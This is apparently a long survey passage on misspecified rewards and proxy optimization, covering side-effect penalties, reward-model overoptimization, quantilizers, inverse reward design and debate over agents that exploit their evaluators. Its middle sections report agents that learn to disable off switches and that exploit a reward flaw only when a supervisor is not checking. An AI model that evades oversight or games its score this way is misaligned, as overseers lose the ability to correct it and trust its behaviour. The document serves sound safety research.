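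The theorems also concern where optimization ends, but the process can look successful along the way because true value may rise before it falls. A robot that starts with 1 unit of speed and 9 of care has a true value of 4. As it shifts effort to speed, the value climbs to 4.47, then drops to 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content and affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. When the designers score only revenue and engagement, utility first rises, then levels off and falls. If those two end up equal and the others drop to zero, the total is about 14.1.

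The contested resource can also be time. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a faulty reward gives $M$ for reaching the real goal but also averages $M/20$ per step for staying at a stepping stone on the way. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If a full round takes 50 steps, pursuing the goal yields about $M/50$ per step, so an agent that maximizes its average reward stays at the stepping stone. A designer could make this mistake with the delivery robot by rewarding it for holding the gate key because the key is valuable. The key has a high value estimate only because it leads to a delivery, and a robot rewarded for holding it might never open the gate.

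### Penalties for side effects

One remedy is to penalise the agent for changes nobody asked for. In the strictest version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the agent must leave every attribute outside its score unchanged. If the score matches the person's utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in score is a gain in utility. A robot that starts with speed 2, care 5 and 3 spare units raises speed to 5 and reaches the optimum. But a robot that starts with speed 1, care 9 and no spare units leaves its owner's utility at 4. It can't move effort from care to speed because that would be a side effect, even though its owner would welcome the change.

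A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Let the score be $\sqrt{s} - k\,|c - c_0|$, where $c_0$ is the initial amount of care. Starting from 5 units each of speed and care, extra speed initially adds about 0.22 per unit to $\sqrt{s}$, so any $k$ above that keeps the robot from trading care for speed. With $k = 0.18$, it trades 2.7 units. The designer has to choose $k$ without a measure of what care is worth, and the lack of that measure was the reason for leaving care out of the score.

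The designer also has to decide what counts as a change. One proposal that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss compares the predicted world with the world as it would have been if the agent had never existed. They expect that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant will remain difficult. In addition, a planner can penalize only the changes that its world model predicts. If the map shows the flower bed as grass, no penalty, however it is defined, will count the crushed flowers.

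Alternatively, the owner can keep revising the score. At speed 1 and care 9, an extra unit of speed is worth about 0.5 and an extra unit of care only 0.17, so she has the robot work on speed. At 5 and 5 the two are worth the same, and she stops it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions lead to steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste what it takes from the ignored attributes and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. Without the assumption about waste, the most she can guarantee is zero gain, by switching the robot off at once. She also needs to know which attributes matter most at each moment, and the robot must not interfere with her revisions. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, she can reach the best possible state by combining the methods. At each revision, she lets the robot trade only between the attribute where a unit of the resource is worth most and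 the one where it is worth least, and freezes the others.

### Errors in the score

The discussion so far has assumed that the score is incomplete but accurate about what it measures. Learned scores also contain errors, and a planner that searches for the highest score tends to choose plans whose scores are most overestimated.

Take $N$ candidates that are all worth 0, and let the score of each be off by an independent error from a standard normal distribution. Each score is right on average. The highest of them is not, because its expected value is

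$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ the probability of a value below $x$. This comes to about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100.

If we now add an option that is always worth 2 and always scores 2, the planner takes it only if no worthless candidate scores above 2, which has probability $\Phi(2)^N$. With 10 candidates that probability is 79%, so the planner gets 1.59 on average. With 100 it is 10%, and the average drops to 0.20.

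A scorer's errors are usually larger for options unlike anything in its training data, so a planner can pick an option because it is strange. Say ten familiar plans are worth 1 each, with a standard error of 0.2, and ten strange plans are worth nothing, with a standard error of 2. The best familiar score is about 1.31 on average and the best strange one about 3.08, so the planner will usually pick a strange plan, even though no designer gave points for strangeness. Experiments on language models, described later, show how quality can fall when a program optimizes a learned reward too hard.

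Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from an imperfect reward grows as its errors get larger and as the penalty $\lambda$ gets weaker. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging $n$ reward models brings the result closer to that of an ideal reward at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the example, averaging four scorers with independent errors halves the standard error. The highest score among 100 worthless candidates then averages 1.25, and the sure option wins more than 99% of the time. This requires training and running three more scorers, which help only if they make different mistakes. If half the variance of their errors is shared, the top score still averages 1.98 with four scorers and stays above 1.77 with any number.

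Another remedy is to lower the scores of plans far from the data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to best-of-$n$ sampling from a language model. The method subtracts a penalty that should be small for typical answers and large for untypical ones, which gives a cautious lower estimate of an answer's quality. In the example, subtracting two standard errors brings the best familiar score to 0.91 and the best strange one to −0.92, so the planner returns to the familiar plans. However, the planner would also reject a strange plan that really was worth 3, since that plan would score about −1. Because the penalty is also learned, a hard enough search may find strange plans whose penalty is too small.

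The planner can also search less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines two softer forms of best-of-$n$. *Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, favouring high scores. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of answers and keeps the top one. It has one setting to adjust, and its results are almost the same as those of the formula in the discussion of ties, with a gap in KL divergence of about 0.001. But the right setting depends on how large the scorer's errors are, and a designer who knew that precisely could correct the errors themselves.

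### Treating the score as evidence

A robot could also take into account that its designer may have forgotten something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava, for which her reward has no meaningful value.

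On maps without lava, a reward that punishes lava severely leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it. So the fact that Alice wrote down the second doesn't show that she would have rejected the first. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote for features such as grass and distance, and $w^*$ the weights that express what she wants. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, E[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\right),$$

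where $\xi$ is the path the robot takes on the test maps when it follows $\tilde{w}$, $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of that path, and $\beta$ says how good a designer Alice is. In words, she is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she likes on the maps she has in mind. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. The weight on lava stays wide open, because lava appeared on none of her maps.

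The doubt alone doesn't change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the path across the lava takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12, each step subtracts 1 from the score, and the robot considers three values for crossing lava equally likely: 0, −10 and +5. The average is −1.67, so the lava path scores −9.67 and still beats the detour's −12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case. The lava path then scores −18, and the robot takes the detour.

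In their simulations, lava covered 5% of the new maps, and this robot stepped on it in fewer runs than one that took Alice's reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava and instead received 50 numbers about each patch of ground. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward applied to the labels. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference became harder, because it had to find a reward linear in the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned on the labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

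This caution would also make the robot avoid a pot of gold of an unfamiliar kind, because it would have the same doubts about the gold as about lava. Worst-case scores also depend on where each feature's zero is set, which is often arbitrary, so the designer has to choose a reference point. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and its inference is slow because it involves solving planning problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer about doubtful cases will be a better use of the uncertainty than avoiding them.

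The robot might query a language model instead of asking Alice. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), one of the inventors of inverse reward design, recalls an old worry about a robot that is told to clean up a room and clears away a beautiful house of cards because it has no information that anyone cares about it. She points out that Google's model Gemini does have that information. Her concern has shifted to systems that have information about what people would object to but optimize for something else. In the terms used here, the world model can represent the house of cards and the owner's dismay while both remain an unscored difference. Dragan considers it promising to use the model's answers as part of the target. But she also shows a model that refused to give people an illusion of happiness when it had to explain its answer, and agreed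 to do so when it could reply only yes or no. A score built on such answers would change with the wording of the question.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A *quantilizer* limits how far the agent can follow the score, whereas the remedies so far try to repair the score itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the work in which Jessica Taylor introduced the idea. The designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top tenth, in proportion to their original probabilities.

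If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution, a $q$-quantilizer chooses it with probability at most $D(a)/q$. Its expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose couriers cross the flower bed on 1% of trips and each crossing causes \$50 of damage, for an average of \$0.50 per trip. A 0.1-quantilizer crosses on at most 10% of trips, so its damage averages at most \$5 per trip. A robot that always takes the fastest route causes \$50 of damage per trip if that route crosses the bed. A 0.01-quantilizer might cause the same damage if the couriers' fastest trips are the ones that cross the bed. A quantilizer that uses the couriers' trips as its trusted distribution will not choose the new gate, because no courier has used it.

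The bound applies to each decision separately. A robot that makes three decisions in a row, each as a 0.1-quantilizer, can follow a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as often as the couriers do. MIRI's summary lists poor performance in repeated games among the method's weaknesses.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer's guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. The guarantee is the best available if there is a limit to how much good the unscored effects can do. Suppose half the couriers drive slowly and earn goodwill worth 10, while the other half drive fast and cause damage worth 10. The unscored effects average zero, so the couriers as a group look harmless, but a 0.5-quantilizer that ranks by speed copies only the fast ones and loses 10 per trip. If goodwill could be arbitrarily large, it could offset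 arbitrarily large damage in the average, and only copying all the couriers would have any guarantee. If instead the unscored harm is limited but the good is not, Carey proves that either plain copying or plain maximizing has the best guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor score. The first score rewarded a car for being far to the right, the second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the third was the normal points in a pinball game where a player can earn points endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize these scores parked the car on the right-hand hill, made the robot fall over, and trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with a network that imitated all the human demonstrations, the quantilizer with $q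 = 0.01$ did substantially better in the hopper task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball tasks.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from the theory, since only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. One likely reason is that the top 1% of the demonstrations included only about four games of pinball, which is very little data to train a network on, compared with about 38 runs for the hopper. The theorem assumes that the agent can sample exactly from the trusted distribution.

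*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a related method that needs no human examples. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 20 states pass the threshold and a faulty sensor inflates the reward of one, the agent picks that state 5% of the time. A maximizer would pick it every time if its observed reward were the highest. The method works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and visiting every state once does no harm.

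### Effects that reach the agent only through training

A planner can't account for an effect missing from its world model, but an agent that learns from the rewards it actually receives sometimes can, because those rewards reflect the effect even if the agent doesn't represent it.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, examine the case where something comes between an agent's choice and what it then does. A supervisor may override a dangerous action, or a damaged motor may carry out the wrong one. They extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, by a function

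$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s),$$

the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. The result is a *modified-action Markov decision process*. Since $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation and intervenes in reality if it misbehaves there.

Whether an agent adapts to the modification depends on how its learning algorithm estimates the future. *Q-learning* stores a value estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and moves it towards

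$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which assumes that the agent will carry out the best action in the next state $s'$. *Sarsa* replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action. In the version that Langlois and Everitt call *virtual Sarsa*, this is an action drawn from the agent's own policy. In *empirical Sarsa* it is the action that the agent actually carried out, after any intervention. *Evolution strategies* don't estimate values of single actions at all. They try out variations of the policy and favour those that earn more in total.

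The difference shows when a warden with a remote control stands at the gate in the park wall. Driving through the gate earns 10, but half the time the warden stops the robot, which ends the trip with no reward. The gate is one step away, and a detour of one further step lets the robot disable the remote control. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Q-learning values going straight to the gate at $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and the detour at $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so the robot leaves the remote control alone. Because half of the actions at the gate were stops, empirical Sarsa values the direct route at $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and the robot learns to disable the remote control without needing any concept of a warden.

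Langlois and Everitt prove which behaviour each algorithm settles on, for agents that keep a table of values and try every action in every state infinitely often. The proof for Empirical Sarsa needs a further condition, because a stable solution doesn't always exist. They also trained the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky, which gave a small reward but made many of its later actions random.

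| Algorithm | Response to modified actions | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Ignores them | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Adapts to later ones, ignores the current one | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Adapts to all of them | Yes | No |

Earlier researchers had suspected that whether an algorithm ignores the modifications depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following or, like Q-learning, about a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores the modifications.

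In a more extreme case of this adaptation, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, she aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The environment swaps the agent's choice of place 10% of the time.

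Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and were repeatedly caught, for an average reward of −2.6 per episode. Empirical Sarsa also exploited the flaw everywhere but chose the simulation, averaging 0.6. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which completes the task honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. It averages 2.7, compared with 1.8 for completing the task honestly in both. Langlois and Everitt say the two algorithms with the lowest reward are arguably preferable because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

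A designer can therefore choose an algorithm that ignores interventions, so that the agent doesn't learn to evade supervision. But such an algorithm also ignores damage to the agent, which is why the agents that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. If the designer knows beforehand that the whisky is damage rather than supervision, she can record the action that the agent chose before the whisky altered it. The drunken stumbling then counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This is possible only when the modification depends on nothing but the agent's choice in its current state, which rules out a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

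## The dispute over agents that search for high-scoring plans

Most of the remedies described so far repair the score or limit the search, but the agent still looks for plans with high scores. In two essays from 2022, TurnTrout argued that designers should not build agents with this aim, because an agent that wants a high score has a reason to look for errors in the score. In the online debate that followed, critics asked what an agent should want instead, and whether the alternative would be any safer.

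### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high evaluation

Suppose a company wants an AI system that makes as many diamonds as possible. A proposer generates plans, and an evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. The company trains the proposer to find plans that the evaluator rates highly. TurnTrout argues that even if this training works perfectly, it produces an agent whose goal is high ratings, and which makes diamonds only when that is the best way to get high ratings. Such an agent has a strong incentive to look for plans that cause the evaluator to predict an enormous number of diamonds in error.

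He illustrates this with a mother whose son neglects his schoolwork. She could make him want to follow plans she would rate as hard-working and well-behaved, or she could make him want to work hard and behave well. At first the two versions of the boy act alike. The boy who wants good ratings checks his plans against a mental model of his mother. As he gets cleverer, he notices that plans score slightly better if they bring him near his gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. Eventually he discovers that writing certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who wants to work hard has no reason to write the symbols, because writing them wouldn't get any work done.

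The argument concerns what the finished agent pursues, so it doesn't rule out using ratings in training. It also applies to agents that don't tamper with anything physical, since the evaluator can be a formula in the agent's head. People can compare plans by how good they seem without being like the boy who wants ratings. In TurnTrout's example, someone thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He uses the evaluation as a means to a good day. If his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, a plan that got a high rating by confusing his judgement would meet that goal just as well.

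TurnTrout doubts that building a better evaluator would solve the problem. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train one that is secure against an equally intelligent proposer, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter. Checking a plan is normally easier than devising one, but he thinks this advantage disappears when the proposer knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to mislead it. He expects the same trouble with goals as simple as planting flowers, which suggests to him that the problem comes from the design rather than from the difficulty of defining the goal.

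One reader objected that the argument proves too much, because a scoring function that gives 1 to a single fully written-out plan and 0 to every other plan can't be exploited. TurnTrout agreed and limited his claim to cases where the designer couldn't have written the plan herself, which still covers most of the reasons for building a planner.

### How many plans a realistic agent considers

TurnTrout also objects to the view that real agents approximate an ideal agent that scores every possible plan. If there are $10^{20}$ possible plans and one in a trillion has a wildly inflated score, an exhaustive search finds 100 million such plans. Someone choosing among three research projects runs a much smaller risk, such as undervaluing one because he was grumpy when he considered it.

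He claims that realistic agents generate a few plans and also steer their own planning, for example by asking whether another hour of thought is worthwhile. They don't look for the plan that would persuade them most, because they expect such a search to turn up bad plans. In his story, the boy who wants to work hard meets friends who are talking about a video game. The boy predicts that he will daydream in his maths class, traces this to the conversation, and walks off to discuss homework with one of them. He evaluates some options along the way, but only to get his work done.

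A critic replied that considering only two or three plans isn't safer in itself, because the agent doesn't draw them at random from all possible plans. Suppose one possible plan in a million fools the evaluator. Three random plans would include such a plan about three times in a million. But if designers train the generator on the evaluator's scores until 30% of its proposals fool the evaluator, at least one of three plans will do so 66% of the time. Training has then already done the searching, even though the agent searches very little when it acts. A generator that learned from careful people could instead make such plans rarer than they would be in a random draw, so the number of plans matters less than how they are generated.

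Another critic argued that people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans because such searches work, and that nobody has a safe method to replace them. The critic thought the closest thing to a solution was a similar search with a better score. TurnTrout answered that he objected to designs that need an evaluator no plan can exploit, not to planning itself. He thought these designs also wasted computation, since the agent has to protect its evaluator from its own search. But he said he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, and that an agent with bad values would still be deadly.

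One reader imagined the boy who wants to work hard reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. TurnTrout also agreed that an error in the boy's predictions could lead to this terrible mistake. The difference, he said, is that this boy doesn't look for such errors on purpose and would want to avoid them.

Some of the disagreement arose because "optimizing an evaluation" can mean two things. One participant distinguished the claim that people act on plans that feel like a good idea, which is close to a tautology, from the claim that people try to maximize that feeling, which describes a hedonist. TurnTrout's objection is aimed at agents like the hedonist, but the argument about unscored differences covers both kinds of agent, since both choose by an internal rating.

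When TurnTrout later reread his essay, he still liked it but called it a "medium-sized insight" that applies "sometimes" to agents such as humans, and perhaps eventually to agents built from language models. This claim is more modest than the one in the original essays, which called designs that search for high-scoring plans doomed.

### Slightly wrong values

An agent that values diamonds can also fail if training gives it slightly wrong values. The boy might come to value challenges instead of hard work, enrol in increasingly hard courses, and get worse grades. If an agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, trainers might think the diamonds are real, reward it, and so teach it to value pictures. Or they might reward it for planning to make pretty, transparent rocks, which works well at first, but later the agent fills the universe with clear quartz. These agents don't need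 to fool anyone after training to leave the company without diamonds.

TurnTrout replied that values tolerate errors better than evaluators do. If one fanatic prefers pink diamonds and another prefers white ones, both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an agent that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not make them. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, such as a habit of adding more diamonds to a plan whenever that is easy. An agent that lost this habit would tailor fewer plans to diamonds, but it could still make them. The critic accepted that losing part of a value may do little harm, but thought the danger was a value aimed at the wrong thing, which the agent then pursues with all its intelligence.

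In a long exchange with this critic, a defender of TurnTrout's position argued that an agent that seeks high evaluations needs both the intended motive and an evaluator it can't fool, while an agent that values diamonds needs only the intended motive. The critic replied that designers can't instil that motive unless they judge the agent's plans accurately during training, since whenever they mistake a picture for diamonds, they teach it the wrong value. The critic added that designers who could judge plans that well would already have the evaluator that the other design requires.

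The critic called this argument loose and pointed to a possible flaw. An evaluator that is 80% of the way to perfect might be good enough for instilling values, while an agent that searches for the evaluator's mistakes might require one that is 99% or more of the way there. Much of the dispute depends on this difference. During training, the evaluator rates the plans of an agent that is still developing and may not be trying to mislead anyone. Afterwards, in the design that TurnTrout attacks, it has to withstand plans that a more capable agent has selected for their high ratings. The critic proposed giving the evaluator more information, including the agent's reasoning and even its entire training history. The evaluator could also reject any plan that would make the agent much smarter without improving the evaluator to match. The critic granted that an evaluator is easier to fool if it is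 given only the finished plan.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) supports part of each position. It considers methods that use a helper system to align a main system, and subjectively rates how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. It rates many methods as high-risk, and imitation of human behaviour as low to medium risk. It treats flaws in the helper as the greater worry because they can affect the main system's alignment, which agrees with the critic's view that accurate evaluation during training is essential. But it also holds that an aligned main system isn't necessarily dangerous just because someone could exploit it, which fits TurnTrout's view that an agent with good values needn't withstand every possible trick.

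The defender had also claimed that an agent that seeks high evaluations works against its own interests, but withdrew this as a general claim. If the agent wants only a high rating, a rating that misjudges the diamonds isn't a mistake by the agent's own standard.

By the end, both agreed that neither design is obviously more promising. The defender still preferred to instil values directly, arguing that if researchers could read an agent's reasons well enough to catch it fooling an evaluator, they could use the same skill to shape its motives instead of relying on a restraint it doesn't want. The critic leaned towards evaluation when designers don't yet know what they want. An evaluator can give its highest rating to a plan that helps designers find out whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, whereas trainers who instil a value have to decide which stones to reward.

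### Counterfeit money

A related exchange concerned an agent that has learned to earn money by doing tasks. Its value estimate is high for any predicted state in which it has a lot of banknotes, and equally high if the notes are counterfeit, because no counterfeits occurred in training. The agent's world model can predict how to print counterfeits and distinguishes them from real notes, but the value estimate does not score this difference.

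The counterfeiting plan gets a high score because the value estimate is wrong about an accurately predicted outcome. Self-deception is different. If the agent considered altering its memory to make itself believe it has a million dollars, the world model would correctly predict a future with the belief but without the money, and the value estimate for that future would be low. Both participants expected an agent to reject that plan.

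For the agent to choose it, four conditions must hold:

- The world model can work out that the plan leads to a large pile of notes.
- The value estimate for counterfeit notes is about as high as for real ones, or higher.
- The plan generator proposes counterfeiting before the agent settles on another plan.
- Counterfeiting scores higher than the honest plans in the candidate set, after any costs that the score includes.

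Suppose honest work brings in \$60,000, while a press that costs \$200,000 can print counterfeit notes with a face value of \$1 million. A faulty value estimate that counts the counterfeits at face value gives honest work a score of 60,000 and counterfeiting a score of 800,000. If the estimate treated counterfeits as worthless, counterfeiting would score −200,000. An agent using the faulty estimate picks counterfeiting whenever that plan is among the candidates.

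One participant thought the agent would rarely propose counterfeiting, because the generator's training strengthened steps that led to real pay, such as looking for available tasks and completing them. Counterfeiting takes different steps, and the agent never received feedback favouring them. When it plans, it looks for ways to reach its current subgoal, not for whatever would produce the highest value estimate. This participant also found the setup odd, because if the world model represents the difference between working and running a printing press, the value estimate has access to that difference too and might generalize from it correctly.

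The opponent replied that an intelligent agent can think of plans it has never tried, as Nikola Tesla did when he came up with the three-phase motor without having seen one. An agent that can think of opening a print shop is close to thinking of printing money. People who value saving lives have considered freezing heads so that someone can later upload the minds into a computer simulation, although neither evolution nor their own experience prepared them for that plan.

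The generator may also learn the value estimate's mistakes directly. In *actor-critic* methods, a value estimate supplies the feedback that trains the part of the agent that chooses actions. If this estimate is too high for blue diamonds, training pushes the agent too strongly towards them, and it might paint its diamonds blue if it later finds a bucket of blue paint. This example requires blue diamonds to have appeared in training. Because counterfeits never appeared, training didn't push the agent towards them specifically, and the opponent has to rely on the agent's ability to generalize.

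Both participants accepted that an agent optimizes its value estimate if it runs a tree search and picks the action with the highest estimate. The sceptic of the counterfeiting story added that this design still needs something to propose the actions. The two still disagreed about how likely a trained generator is to propose a plan that exploits the estimate, and neither had measured that probability.

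### Conditional sampling and maximization

Some participants thought a safer agent might sample a plausible plan that works instead of maximizing a score. One compared the brain to an image generator guided by a classifier. A generative model supplies plausible plans, and a check on whether a plan achieves its purpose steers the choice. Maximizing the score on that check alone would produce nonsense, or perhaps a plan to make a plan to make a plan. Another participant replied that such sampling is a kind of maximization with a penalty for unlikely actions.

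Let $M(a)$ be the probability that the generator proposes plan $a$, $u(a)$ the plan's score, and $\Pi$ any probability distribution over plans. The reply considers the $\Pi$ that maximizes the expected score minus the KL divergence from the generator, which is the same trade-off as in the training of language models, with $\lambda = 1$. A rearrangement shows why the solution again weights the generator's probabilities by the exponential of the score:

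$$E_\Pi[u] - \mathrm{KL}(\Pi \,\|\, M) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\Pi \,\|\, \Pi^*), \qquad \Pi^*(a) = \frac{M(a)\,e^{u(a)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\Pi^*$ add up to 1. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of $\Pi$ is $\Pi^*$. Now let $u$ be 0 for plans that succeed, and let it go to minus infinity for all others. In this limit $\Pi^*$ becomes the generator's distribution conditional on success.

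For example, suppose the delivery robot's generator proposes the road 60% of the time, the footpath 30% and the flower bed 10%, and we condition on arriving within ten minutes. The road takes 12 minutes, which rules it out, so the robot takes the footpath on 75% of trips and the flower bed on 25%. A robot that maximized speed over the same three routes would cross the flower bed every time.

The reply is right about distributions, but a sampled plan doesn't necessarily maximize anything. A sceptic gave the example of asking the language model GPT-3 for an essay of 600 tokens, or word pieces, in praise of a company. Drawing five essays and keeping the most positive one should give a reasonable result. Searching all possible texts for the best combination of positivity and probability might return the word "good" 600 times.

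Suppose the model writes each of a million ordinary essays with a probability of about one in a million, and a text that repeats one word with a probability of one in 10,000. The repetitive text is then the most probable single text, 100 times likelier than any particular essay, but sampling almost always returns an ordinary essay. Two of the participants agreed in private messages that conditioning solves a maximization problem over distributions, but they had found no argument that it solves one over individual plans. Another participant correctly noted that any procedure can count as maximization if its output scores 1 and everything else scores 0, but this doesn't tell us whether the procedure exploits errors in a learned score.

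Sampling usually gives the same result as maximizing when the differences in score are large enough to outweigh the generator's probabilities. Suppose the ordinary essays all score the same. If the repeated word scores 5 higher, $\Pi^*$ gives it a probability of 1.5%, and if it scores 12 higher, 94%. As the differences grow without limit, sampling approaches always choosing the highest-scoring text that the generator can produce.

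Conditioning on a rare event can cause a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator approves any plan that it predicts will yield a billion diamonds. If one in a billion proposed plans would actually yield them, and one in a million only fools the evaluator, 99.9% of the approved plans are fakes. An agent that samples from the approved plans will almost certainly pick a fake, even though it never searched for the highest score.

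In the exchange about counterfeit money, both participants agreed that moderate selection can be safe. One imagined drawing 10,000 pictures from a program that generates faces and keeping the five that a face classifier scores highest, and bet that all five would still be faces. The other expected the same, and explained it by counting *bits* of selection, where each bit halves the share of pictures that pass. Picking the best of 10,000 amounts to about 13 bits. If only about one picture in a million fools the classifier, finding one takes about 20 bits, and 10,000 draws include one about 1% of the time, while 10 million draws almost always do. To apply this rule to plans, a designer has to know how rare the plans that fool the evaluator are, and the generator's training can change that.

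## Experiments on machines that plan by sampling

Researchers can measure both what a planning machine proposes and how it ranks those proposals. In a simulator, they carry out every proposal, restoring the same starting situation each time. This shows whether the planner failed because it proposed nothing good or because it ranked a good proposal too low.

In most of these experiments, missing candidates cause more failures than poor ranking. But the proportions depend on the task and on how widely the planner searches, and in one maze poor ranking causes more failures.

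### Rare good actions and a learned guide

Lioutas, Lavington and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Critic Sequential Monte Carlo*, in which a point has to reach a goal while avoiding walls and moving opponents. They started from *sequential Monte Carlo*, which extends many possible paths one step at a time, dropping paths with low weights and copying paths with high weights after each step. Their proposal distribution draws random steps towards the goal and ignores the obstacles. In a course with two gates and three opponents, 10 paths were too few to find a way through without a collision, while 10,000 were enough.

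One problem is that the penalty comes only at the moment of collision. Until then, a path heading into a trap looks as good as any other, and by the time the method drops it, the surviving paths may be stuck in the same trap. Lioutas and colleagues therefore trained a value estimate of how likely a path is to avoid later collisions, and used it to decide which paths to keep. They divided its effect out of the weights, so that with enough paths the method still samples from the distribution that the original reward defines. With the value estimate, the method needed only 10 paths.

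They also ran the methods from 500 random starting positions. This table gives the percentage of runs that hit something or left the area:

| Method | 1 path | 10 paths | 50 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 77.6 | 45.8 | 18.4 |
| Value estimate as guide | 77.6 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| Value estimate, 1,024 possible steps per path | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

With one path and one possible step, the guide makes no difference because it has nothing to choose between. In the last row, the program draws 1,024 possible steps for each path and scores them all before computing where any of them leads, which takes much less computation than extending 1,024 paths. Drawing that many steps without the value estimate lowers the failure rate for a single path only to 57.8%. The extra steps help much more when the program uses the value estimate to choose among them.

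The method also works when the proposals come from a model of human driving and the other cars replay recorded traffic. At one American intersection, it cut the collision rate from 0.87% to 0.09%. In all these tests, the planner used the simulator as its world model, so its predictions were exact.

### Executing every candidate

Zhang and Li examined planners whose world models are learned and therefore make mistakes. They used two published models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which score a plan by how close its predicted outcome is to a picture of the goal. In PointMaze, the planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. In Wall, it moves from one room to another through a single door, and in Push-T it pushes a T-shaped block into a given position and orientation. The planner used the cross-entropy method to run either a small search of 5 rounds of 64 candidate plans or the full search from the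 models' original evaluation, 30 rounds of 300. For each of 144 episodes per task, the researchers then restored the starting state and executed every candidate from the last round.

On PointMaze with the small search, at least one of the final candidates succeeded in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored one succeeded in only 56.2%. A candidate picked at random would have succeeded 34.0% of the time. Choosing by score was therefore better than chance, but in about a third of all episodes it missed a candidate that would have succeeded. On Push-T, at least one candidate succeeded in only 26.4% of episodes. The top-scored candidate succeeded in 18.1% and a random one in 1.8%, so choosing by score worked in most of the episodes where any candidate succeeded.

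The percentages for JEPA-WM correspond to these numbers of episodes:

| Task and search | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Only lower-scored candidates succeed | No final candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 81 | 49 | 14 |
| PointMaze, full | 109 | 23 | 12 |
| Push-T, small | 26 | 12 | 106 |
| Push-T, full | 96 | 3 | 45 |
| Wall, small | 43 | 9 | 92 |
| Wall, full | 107 | 14 | 23 |

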